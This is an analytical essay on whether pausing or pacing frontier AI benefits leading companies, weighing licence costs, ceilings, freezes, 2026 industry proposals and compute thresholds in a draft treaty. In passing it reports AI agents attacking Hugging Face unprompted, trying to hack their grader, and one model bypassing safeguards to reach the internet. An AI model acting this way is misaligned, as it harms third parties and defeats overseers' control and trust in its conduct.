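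### A licence with and without an exemption

The following numbers are invented. A company called Large has yearly revenue of $20 billion. A company called Small has yearly revenue of $100 million and a profit of $8 million. A new law requires every developer to hold a licence, and the audits, security measures and legal staff cost $10 million a year whatever the developer's size.

Large pays 0.05% of its revenue for the licence and Small pays 10%. Small now loses $2 million a year and closes. If half of Small's sales go to Large, and Large keeps 40% of that money after the cost of serving the new customers, Large earns an extra $20 million. After paying for the licence, Large is $10 million better off than before the law.

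Large gains only if Small closes. A fixed cost does not raise the cost of serving one more customer, so if patient investors had kept Small open, it would have had no reason to raise prices or sell less. Large would then have paid $10 million and gained nothing. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that most of the theory after Salop and Scheffman concerns costs that grow with output. Most of the burden of an AI licence is fixed, so the question is how many developers would leave the market or never enter it.

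Suppose the law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million. Small keeps its $8 million profit, Large pays $10 million, and Large no longer has a selfish reason to support the law. But a developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million then owes $10 million, so it may prefer to stay small or sell itself to Large. A duty that grows in stages with revenue would avoid this.

Illinois's SB 315 contains a revenue threshold of this kind, and New York has switched to one. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, but later amendments replaced this with yearly revenue above $500 million. The revenue test exempts a startup that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet from the duties that apply to large developers. The first version would have covered that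 startup once it trained a large model.

That gap is tolerable in a law about reports and audits, but it would defeat a pause, because investors could fund an exempt startup to train the forbidden model. A pause therefore has to set its limit in compute and exempt nobody above it. Small developers don't need a revenue exemption, since they can't afford enough compute to reach the limit.

### A ceiling and a freeze

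The cost of paperwork is small compared with the cost of training and the profit from having the best model. Suppose Large spends $5 billion a year training new models and earns $10 billion a year more than it would if its models were only as good as everyone else's. A rival, Follower, has trained models with a fifth as much compute and would need a year to reach Large's present level.

A ceiling at Large's present level stops Large from going higher but lets Follower catch up. Large still spends $1 billion a year on improving models below the limit. A freeze holds both companies at their present levels, and Large stops training altogether. The table also includes a licence that Large obtains and Follower does not. All amounts are invented and in billions of dollars a year.

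| Rule | Large's training costs | Large's extra profit from the best model | Left over | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 10 | 5 | |
| Licence for Large only | 5 | 12 | 7 | +2 |
| Ceiling, first year | 1 | 10 | 9 | +4 |
| Ceiling, each later year | 1 | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Freeze, every year | 0 | 10 | 10 | +5 |

Large gains more from the freeze than from the licence, even though the freeze restricts it and the licence hardly does, because under the freeze it keeps its lead without having to pay for it. Under the ceiling, Large gains at first but loses once Follower has caught up. It ends up $4 billion richer if the ceiling lasts one year, breaks even if it lasts two, and loses $4 billion if it lasts three. A short ceiling is therefore nearly as good for the leaders as a freeze.

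The result changes if catching up takes longer. If Qian is right that Chinese developers lack advanced chips, some followers would probably need well over a year to reach a ceiling, and the leaders would profit until then. But if open-weight models are already good enough for most customers, the extra profit from having the best model is small and shrinks under any rule.

Maya Mikhailov, who runs the company Savvi AI, argues in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models anyway, so the leading labs would earn more by selling what they have than by spending billions on the next model. She adds that a slowdown invites rules against the open-weight and Chinese models that undercut the labs' prices. Minyang Jiang of Credibly replies in the same article that a lab which holds back falls behind whoever continues.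 Both can be right, because Jiang is describing a company that slows down alone, while Mikhailov's argument works best if everyone slows down together. Neither gives figures for what a slowdown would earn or cost a lab.

A ceiling gives developers who are behind the leader a reason to support it. The six-month limit in the 2023 open letter, for example, would have let OpenAI's rivals catch up with GPT-4. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated xAI. This doesn't prove that he was insincere, since he had warned about AI for years, but xAI had nothing to lose from the limit because it had no model yet.

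A freeze would also be harder to negotiate than the table suggests. The authority would have to give each developer a separate limit based on what it had already done, and those with low limits would object. In Stigler's example of oil import quotas, such bargaining gave the smallest refineries import rights equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%. China and the smaller developers would probably demand similar concessions in talks between states, and these would push a freeze towards a ceiling.

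### When a pause is capture

People who worry about AI disagreed over the risk of regulatory capture in 2024, after a widely discussed post argued that AI regulation would itself be unsafe. One participant complained that supporters of strong rules had written very little about how capture could make AI more dangerous. He thought those rules might lead to totalitarian control or put AI in the hands of governments that would align it worse than companies would. Others answered that most policy specialists they knew had considered this and still thought having no rules was riskier.

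A former OpenAI employee in the same discussion favoured a pause because he thought regulatory capture was the most likely outcome. He expected schemes of tests and safety measures to end in a selective pause that spared the large companies, which most needed to stop. A plain halt has fewer details that a company can shape in its favour. But he didn't expect a pause, because he thought the companies were too powerful, and he proposed that developers at least report publicly what their internal systems can do.

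His argument holds for exemptions and technical standards. But the Sunday closing laws were simple and made no exception for any bar, and bootleggers profited because they worked outside the law. Under a pause, developers in countries that had not joined, anyone training in secret, and companies selling models they had trained before the halt would be in the same position. If few countries joined, many developers could profit this way, however simply the pause was worded.

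"A pause is capture" is true of a freeze that leading companies propose while they are ahead, and of a ceiling that ends before anyone has caught up. It is also true of a halt with an exemption for the companies that helped to draft it. "A pause is the opposite of capture" is true of a ceiling that binds the leaders from the first day and lasts long enough for their advantage to shrink. The leaders would pay for such a rule in lost profits, and for that reason they could be expected to fight it. Their support for a proposal is no proof that it is harmful, since a rule can be good for them and for the public. It is a reason to check the details, and five of them deserve the most attention:

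1. Who is exempt? An exemption for small developers removes the leaders' reason to want a costly licence. An exemption for "trusted" developers, or a limit just above what the leaders plan to train, makes the rule a selective one. As with the truck limits in Texas, the exceptions may reveal more than the stated purpose.

2. Who writes the standard? In the thirteenth century, according to Yandle, London's weavers got a clause into Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to have the dimensions used in London. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large AI companies may want their existing practices made law for similar reasons, since they would then pay nothing extra while competitors had to catch up.

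3. Who pays and staffs the evaluators? California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let private bodies certify developers and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits. If developers can choose their certifier, certifiers have a reason to be lenient. AB 1405, another Californian bill, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report their misconduct, which helps only if the state acts on the reports. Experts also told Wei and colleagues that few specialists are independent of the industry and that companies will want to hire the officials who write the first rules.

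4. Does the rule bind its proposer first? A company that asks for a limit it won't reach for two years gives up nothing in the meantime. The same check applies to the essays that Amodei and Altman published in 2026.

5. Who decides when it ends? With the numbers in the table, Large would want a ceiling lifted after one year and a freeze kept for good, so a company's influence over the end date is dangerous in both directions.

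## Judging the leading companies' own proposals of 2026

Anthropic was at or near the front of the AI race in September 2026 when its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. Whether the request would protect Anthropic's lead depends on who has to stop, for how long and on whose orders.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. Since the summer, AI systems had been speeding up work on their own successors (recursive self-improvement). OpenAI's agents had also attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about such behaviour, but that an extra year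 or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by employees of AI companies. Employees see risks that outsiders can't, though many also own shares in companies that might profit from a slower race.

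Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the essay, but he expected research to continue and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Slower releases alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were part of an OpenAI test, not serving customers.

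### The terms of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the request into an outline for a federal law with five principles. He rejected a pause because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on superintelligence.

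The law would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), which describes all five principles. The table lists these principles alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps and OpenAI's proposal.

| Measure | Terms | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January, by at least six weeks, and later still if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety work | Smaller research projects and existing products |
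| Anthropic's trial wait | For 14 days after training, a model that advances the frontier may not help make future models more capable | Safety and security research with the new model, and all research with older ones |
| Legal wait | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successors, which an agency could extend | Training itself, and research with older models |
| Risk assessment | Companies assess risks when they start training a frontier model, start using it internally and release it, and they disclose serious incidents | Everything |
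| Testing and audits | Government agencies or licensed third parties test models, and the authorities may block release, internal use or training if the risk is unacceptable | Every model that passes |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators get access close to that of employees | Everything, since evaluators observe and report |
| Safety standards by capability | The authorities may block training or deployment of a model that reaches a set capability without matching safeguards | Models below that level, and models that meet the standard |
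| OpenAI's limits | Evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of safeguards before each new capability threshold | All present training, until someone sets the first limit |

The power to block training goes beyond what Anthropic had proposed before. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that in June Amodei asked only for a power to block or reverse the release of models that failed mandatory tests. A rule that covers only releases would still let a company use a dangerous model internally, where it could help build the next model.

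Anthropic's six-week delay is narrower than the headlines suggested because it affects pretraining, which SemiAnalysis estimates now takes only a small part of the leading companies' computing. Anthropic has also held back the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and reports fixing over 18,000 security problems. These changes may matter more for safety than the delay.

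OpenAI would measure its thresholds partly by perplexity, which shows how much a text surprises a language model. Testers record the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next, and compute

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of words. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words, so a lower number is better. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress. But the result depends on the text that testers choose. Post-training can also make a model much better at using tools or carrying out long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity alone would therefore miss much of what makes an agent dangerous, and OpenAI proposes to use it together with other evaluations. For the first threshold, it wants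 the main criterion to be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

### How much a waiting period would slow

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a reactor's chain reaction from accelerating. How much the wait slows research depends on how much the new model would have sped it up. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, researchers who have only the old model during a wait of W days lose W × (1 − 1/s) days of progress, measured at the new speed.

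| Speed of research with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in 60 days | Lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old speed | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic trained several models in that year, so a single new one probably speeds up research by much less than a factor of two. If so, the 14-day wait sets Anthropic's research back by less than a week per model.

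The wait would slow progress much more if AI did nearly all the research, which is the situation Amodei wants to control. But even then, it would take about four generations of models to gain one year with 90-day waits, and 26 with 14-day waits. Anthropic's trial therefore tests the procedure but contributes very little to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

A company could also weaken the rule without breaking it. If only a large jump in capability triggers the legal wait, a developer can avoid the wait by improving its model in small steps. Safety research is exempt, but it can be hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. Teaching a model to find errors in code, for example, makes its work easier to check and also makes it a better AI researcher. Under the trial, Anthropic itself decides whether such work counts as safety research.

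### What the companies had done before

Anthropic's record gives some reason for doubt. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the release of more dangerous models to stronger safeguards. The company promised to define the policy's fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having published everything it had promised about the fourth. Anthropic answered that a 2024 revision had replaced the old promise and that its current policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth level.

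In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic later pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this pledge as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

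The November delay did not depend on rivals, so it went further than that pledge. It was also consistent with the February policy, since Anthropic was ahead at the time. This one case doesn't show whether Anthropic would accept a delay while it was behind.

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, a form of post-training by trial and reward, of models it was preparing to deploy. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model had bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI says this came at a "real competitive cost". Both pauses followed incidents,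 whereas Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on AI, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord and warned that one company backing out of such promises is enough to endanger the public.

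### The case against the proposals

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects that the companies can slow down without anyone's permission. If Amodei thinks his models are improving too fast, Sacks argues, he can train them more slowly without any new federal power over other people's models. He also says that relief from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, would create a cartel, and that the proposed evaluators are not independent. Vice President JD Vance expressed the same suspicion with the phrase "Trojan horse", which suggests that the public would welcome a safety measure that hid an advantage for its makers.

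The cartel argument is serious because if the leading companies agreed among themselves to stop training new models, they would have arranged a freeze for their own benefit. Amodei himself acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) shows that antitrust lawyers are already advising on the problem.

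Other critics distrust the people who would make the decisions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially at the suggestion of a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Argil co-founder Le Pogam is more worried about the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who could switch it off.

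The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) notes that Amodei was research director at OpenAI in 2019, when the company withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 for fear of fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and the article argues that new warnings need better evidence. That is fair, but the GPT-2 warning is weak evidence about the risk from agents that have already broken into another company's systems.

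Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, among the risks to investors in its share prospectus. Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did move a training run, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that the company alone decides when the delay ends.

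Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, but this is weak evidence that investors saw the delay as harmless or even profitable. An index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, so some funds had to buy them. Investors may also have been reacting to Amodei's statement that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, since shares in Salesforce and Adobe fell.

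Some critics want far stricter rules. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's principles but wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is an objection only to a pause that leaves them free to continue.

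### Why the companies want a law

Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both shown. But the American labs are only a few months apart, so a leading company can't slow down alone for long without losing its lead. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. If Anthropic alone waited 90 days, and the wait set it back by the full 90 days, a rival three months behind would catch up after one model generation.

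Rivals do continue when one company delays. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it claims that the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic's delay gives Google no reason to wait and may give it a reason to hurry, since customers and investors who lose patience with Anthropic can turn to Google.

For this reason, Amodei argues that only a law can secure wide compliance, UA.News reports. OpenAI complains that it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A law also weakens the cartel objection. If Congress sets the waiting period and an agency enforces it, the companies are obeying a public rule and don't need to bargain over it in private. Lawmakers could therefore refuse a broad antitrust exemption and still pass the waiting period.

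This argument supports a binding law in general, but it doesn't show that the companies have proposed a good one. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

### Checking the terms for capture

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would regulate the leading companies but exempt small developers. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The spending test would cover some well-funded startups that New York's revenue test misses, while most newcomers would still avoid the compliance costs that Le Pogam and The Blaze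 worry about. However, a startup with little revenue that spends $900 million a year could train well above the compute limit without being covered, so a pause could not safely use these thresholds.

Whether the waiting period protects the leader depends on which models trigger it. In Anthropic's trial, only a model that advances the frontier has to wait. A similar law would work much like a ceiling. Requiring every new model near the frontier to wait would be closer to a freeze, because all the leading companies would lose the same amount of time. Mynavi News describes the trigger as a large increase in capability, which could be measured against the developer's own last model or against the best model anywhere. Legislators should insist on comparison with the best model anywhere.

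The proposals would also write much of what Anthropic already does into law. It has begun to assess the risks of internal use and to work with embedded evaluators, so these duties would add little to its work. OpenAI recommends a measure it already uses to track its own progress. This doesn't make the standard a bad one, but an agency should itself choose the tests and the text used to measure perplexity. The blogger thezvi adds that Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework to satisfy California's law, alongside the policy it follows in practice, and expects companies to game written reports if they want to.

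A draft bill that Anthropic has shown privately to members of Congress sets out the terms for evaluators. They would register with the Department of Commerce, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic đề xuất cơ chế đình chỉ các mô hình AI*. This would rule out paying for a favourable verdict, but evaluators would still want to be hired again, so Sacks's doubt about their independence remains reasonable.

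METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before is some evidence that METR is independent, because some of the headlines about it must have been unwelcome to the company. But Anthropic had invited METR in, and thezvi reports that evaluators have not received the full access the labs promised, partly because the labs want to protect their trade secrets. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. American bank examiners work for the regulator, even when bank fees fund it. The same arrangement would suit AI, with developers paying the agency and the agency deciding which examiners to send to each developer.

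Anthropic accepted some limits before asking others to, which counts in its favour. But its own wait is 14 days, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days it recommends the law require. OpenAI's September pause did restrict the company, but the limits it proposes on superintelligence don't yet require it to do anything.

Amodei also asks for some terms that a company seeking protection would normally avoid. He wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they have complied with the law. His requests on China are more convenient for Anthropic. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centres and take stronger measures against distillation. He argues that a longer lead would give American companies room to be careful. These measures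 would also weaken the Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Anthropic's.

Anthropic decides when to end its own delay, but an agency could extend the legal waiting period. OpenAI would relax its limits as confidence in safety grows and human abilities improve. It leaves the final choice to "society", a term too vague to establish whose confidence counts.

### A licence, pacing or a universal restriction

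Amodei's outline combines a waiting period, which paces development, with mandatory tests that come close to a licence. He models the tests on the inspections that aircraft must pass before they may fly. A company that passes them may continue, however powerful its next system is.

His fifth principle could produce a universal restriction. If models became dangerously capable and no company had adequate safeguards, the authorities could stop every covered developer, including Anthropic. This would work like Barten's conditional treaty, but within one country, and would also depend on who bears the burden of proof.

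Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden of proof on the government. Officials could intervene only against a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's controls. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could act on its own to suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

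A court would protect companies from the unaccountable officials Le Pogam fears. But the government could rarely prove that a model still in training poses an imminent danger, so the bill would seldom stop a training run. The essay would have the authorities block models that lack adequate safeguards, whereas the bill would let a model continue until the government proved it dangerous. A legislator who wants the fifth principle to have any effect should make it require developers to demonstrate the safeguards.

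OpenAI's wording comes closer to a universal restriction. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so the limit would be a ceiling on capability that no developer could escape by showing that its system was well behaved. But Altman calls it "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and the statement names no authority to enforce it. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more concrete, proposing an international agency that could inspect the largest projects and perhaps a cap on how much capability could grow each year. The new limit will not stop any training runs until someone sets a numerical threshold for how capable a system may be.

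## Deciding what is forbidden and at what size

Every pause proposal needs a numerical threshold, as does OpenAI's limit on superintelligence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. An official compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a fixed value, and whoever exceeds it faces stricter rules. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP in this way, and President Biden's executive order on AI used 10²⁶. Those thresholds trigger duties such as testing and reporting, so a badly chosen one mostly wastes effort. In a pause, the threshold triggers a ban, so setting it too low stops harmless work and setting it too high leaves a dangerous training run legal.

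### Five possible triggers

Lawmakers want to forbid dangerous systems, but nobody can measure how dangerous a system is before it exists. The table compares five things they could measure or define instead.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How easy it is to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large training runs, before they start | Gains from better methods and from letting a model think longer | Fairly easy, once the law defines what counts |
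| Size of chip cluster | The capacity for a large run, whoever owns it | Small clusters, and forbidden runs inside a permitted cluster | Easy if inspectors know where the chips are |
| Measured capability | The danger itself, if the test is good | Abilities that no test covers | Hard, and impossible before training |
| Developer's spending | A large company's whole conduct, including its security | Cheap projects, and state projects without public accounts | Easy from audited accounts |
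| Kind of research | New methods that would undermine the other limits | Work done in secret or under another name | Very hard |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favors compute as the trigger for a pause because it is an objective measure and because developers have to plan a large training run's compute in advance, which gives an authority time to refuse permission.

The main weakness of a training-compute threshold became obvious in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini. Both models reason before they answer and do better with more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Yet it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a Californian bill with a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, which the governor vetoed that month.

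*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime imposes any duty based on inference compute, the computing a model uses while answering. A developer can also stay below a training limit by reusing parts of existing models, enlarging one, or fine-tuning one, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

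Even how to count the computing used in training is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing that produced artificial training data, or the wasted part of a run that failed and restarted. A treaty can settle both questions by counting everything. Their hardest case is a powerful model that discovers a method that lets its successor stay under the limit. Whether the successor should be covered depends on how much of the discovery came from the model rather than the people working with it, and no inspector could work that out.

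A capability trigger would avoid these puzzles, but test results arrive too late to prevent the training. It would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would subject them to the rule. Tests are more useful for adjusting a compute limit, because regulators can check what models trained with a given amount of compute can do and raise or lower the limit accordingly.

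Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, for example every developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival state steal an important algorithm, or combine hundreds of small models that are harmless individually. A spending threshold suits the law they have in mind, which would make large developers manage their risks. But like the revenue thresholds in state law, it suits a pause badly because it misses cheap projects. Forbidden runs would also get cheaper over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years, even if chips don't get cheaper.

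### The limits in one draft treaty

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) limits compute, cluster size and research. They describe their numbers as best guesses that need more study.

Nobody would be allowed to train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier in mid-2025, and about a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues don't expect models of this size to be dangerous with the methods of 2025, but they wanted a margin because methods will improve. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what the parties already had, and it made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

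Existing models need a separate rule. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody can withdraw those whose weights are public. The agreement therefore lets people keep using these models but limits any further training to 10²³ FLOP, which rules out large improvements. Because this limit applies to each training run, negotiators should add that successive runs on the same model count together, so that a developer can't get around the limit by splitting its training into smaller runs.

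For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show their code and data to the treaty's technical body, use only methods from an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission, because models of that size have seemed harmless so far and a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed 10²² FLOP by accident. The technical body could permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety testing, unless the United States or China objected. Companies would have the most to gain from lobbying over these exceptions.

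The limit on clusters is 16 H100-equivalents, meaning the combined speed of sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Anyone with more would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would be affected. The number also fits the compute limits. Running at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, sixteen unmonitored H100s would need only 7.3 days to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations, but two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues consider lowering the number to eight, although clusters of that size would be even harder for inspectors to find.

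The research rules contain no number. They cover four kinds of work:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI
- ways to train across scattered chips or to evade the compute limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- better designs for them

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think compute limits would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. They also fear sudden jumps in efficiency, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A different approach to AI might need few chips, or no specialised ones.

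They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so the restriction would affect few people directly. But the boundary is vague. Officials would have to judge whether a project could "significantly increase model capabilities". This would give them, and anyone who influences them, far more discretion than a limit measured in FLOP would.

The agreement also has a commercial effect that its drafters don't discuss. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the treaty could keep selling it, but a later competitor could not legally train an equal one. The agreement would therefore preserve the leaders' advantage in existing products, although open-weight models would limit what they could charge. To let others catch up, negotiators would have to raise the limit to the leaders' present level, which would reduce the risk of regulatory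 capture but mean accepting more danger.

The largest gap is inference, the use of existing models, which Scher and colleagues leave mostly alone because in August 2025 those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. METR's estimate of how much AI already speeds up Anthropic's work weakens that assumption. Scher and colleagues warned that a later treaty would have to control use as well as training, which is much more invasive.

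### Why a fixed limit weakens

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote his essay on restraining AI development in a personal capacity, calculated how soon a rogue developer could catch up with a leader that had paused. He used a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the rogue has a fraction f of the leader's compute, and the halving time is T, it catches up after

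t = T × log₂(1/f).

The compute requirement must halve 3.3 times before a rogue with a tenth of the compute can meet it, which takes 27 months. A rogue with a hundredth needs 6.6 halvings, or 53 months. Ho and colleagues give a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so the rogue with a tenth might need anywhere from about 17 months to nearly four years.

Carlsmith's calculation assumes that the rogue starts with methods as good as the leader's. If the rogue's methods are eight months behind and improve at the same rate, it needs eight months longer.

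Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining. Some later estimates are close to theirs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Amodei's guess of fourfold a year and a study of AI prices that found threefold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5-fold from the length of tasks that models can complete. That figure includes post-training, but one of its main inputs comes from only two families of models.

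Other recent estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 needed to reach a given score. That requirement fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. The author expects about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, and its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

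| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Catch-up with a tenth of the compute | Catch-up with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| MIRI, forecast | 20-fold | 9 months | 18 months |

The high estimates come from few models and noisy data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of its own method could suggest a yearly improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million times. Developers also tune models to well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. But the best-known low estimate may be too low, because it leaves out post-training, which takes a growing share of training compute. Anyone writing a limit should plan for tenfold progress a year, even though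 it may turn out to be only threefold.

The next table applies both rates to the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The middle columns show how much compute today's methods would need to match a legal run. The last two columns show how long sixteen H100s, the largest unmonitored cluster, would need to match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today.

| Years after signing | Worth of a legal run, threefold fall | Worth of a legal run, tenfold fall | Time for 16 H100s, threefold fall | Time for 16 H100s, tenfold fall |
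|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 8 months | 73 days |
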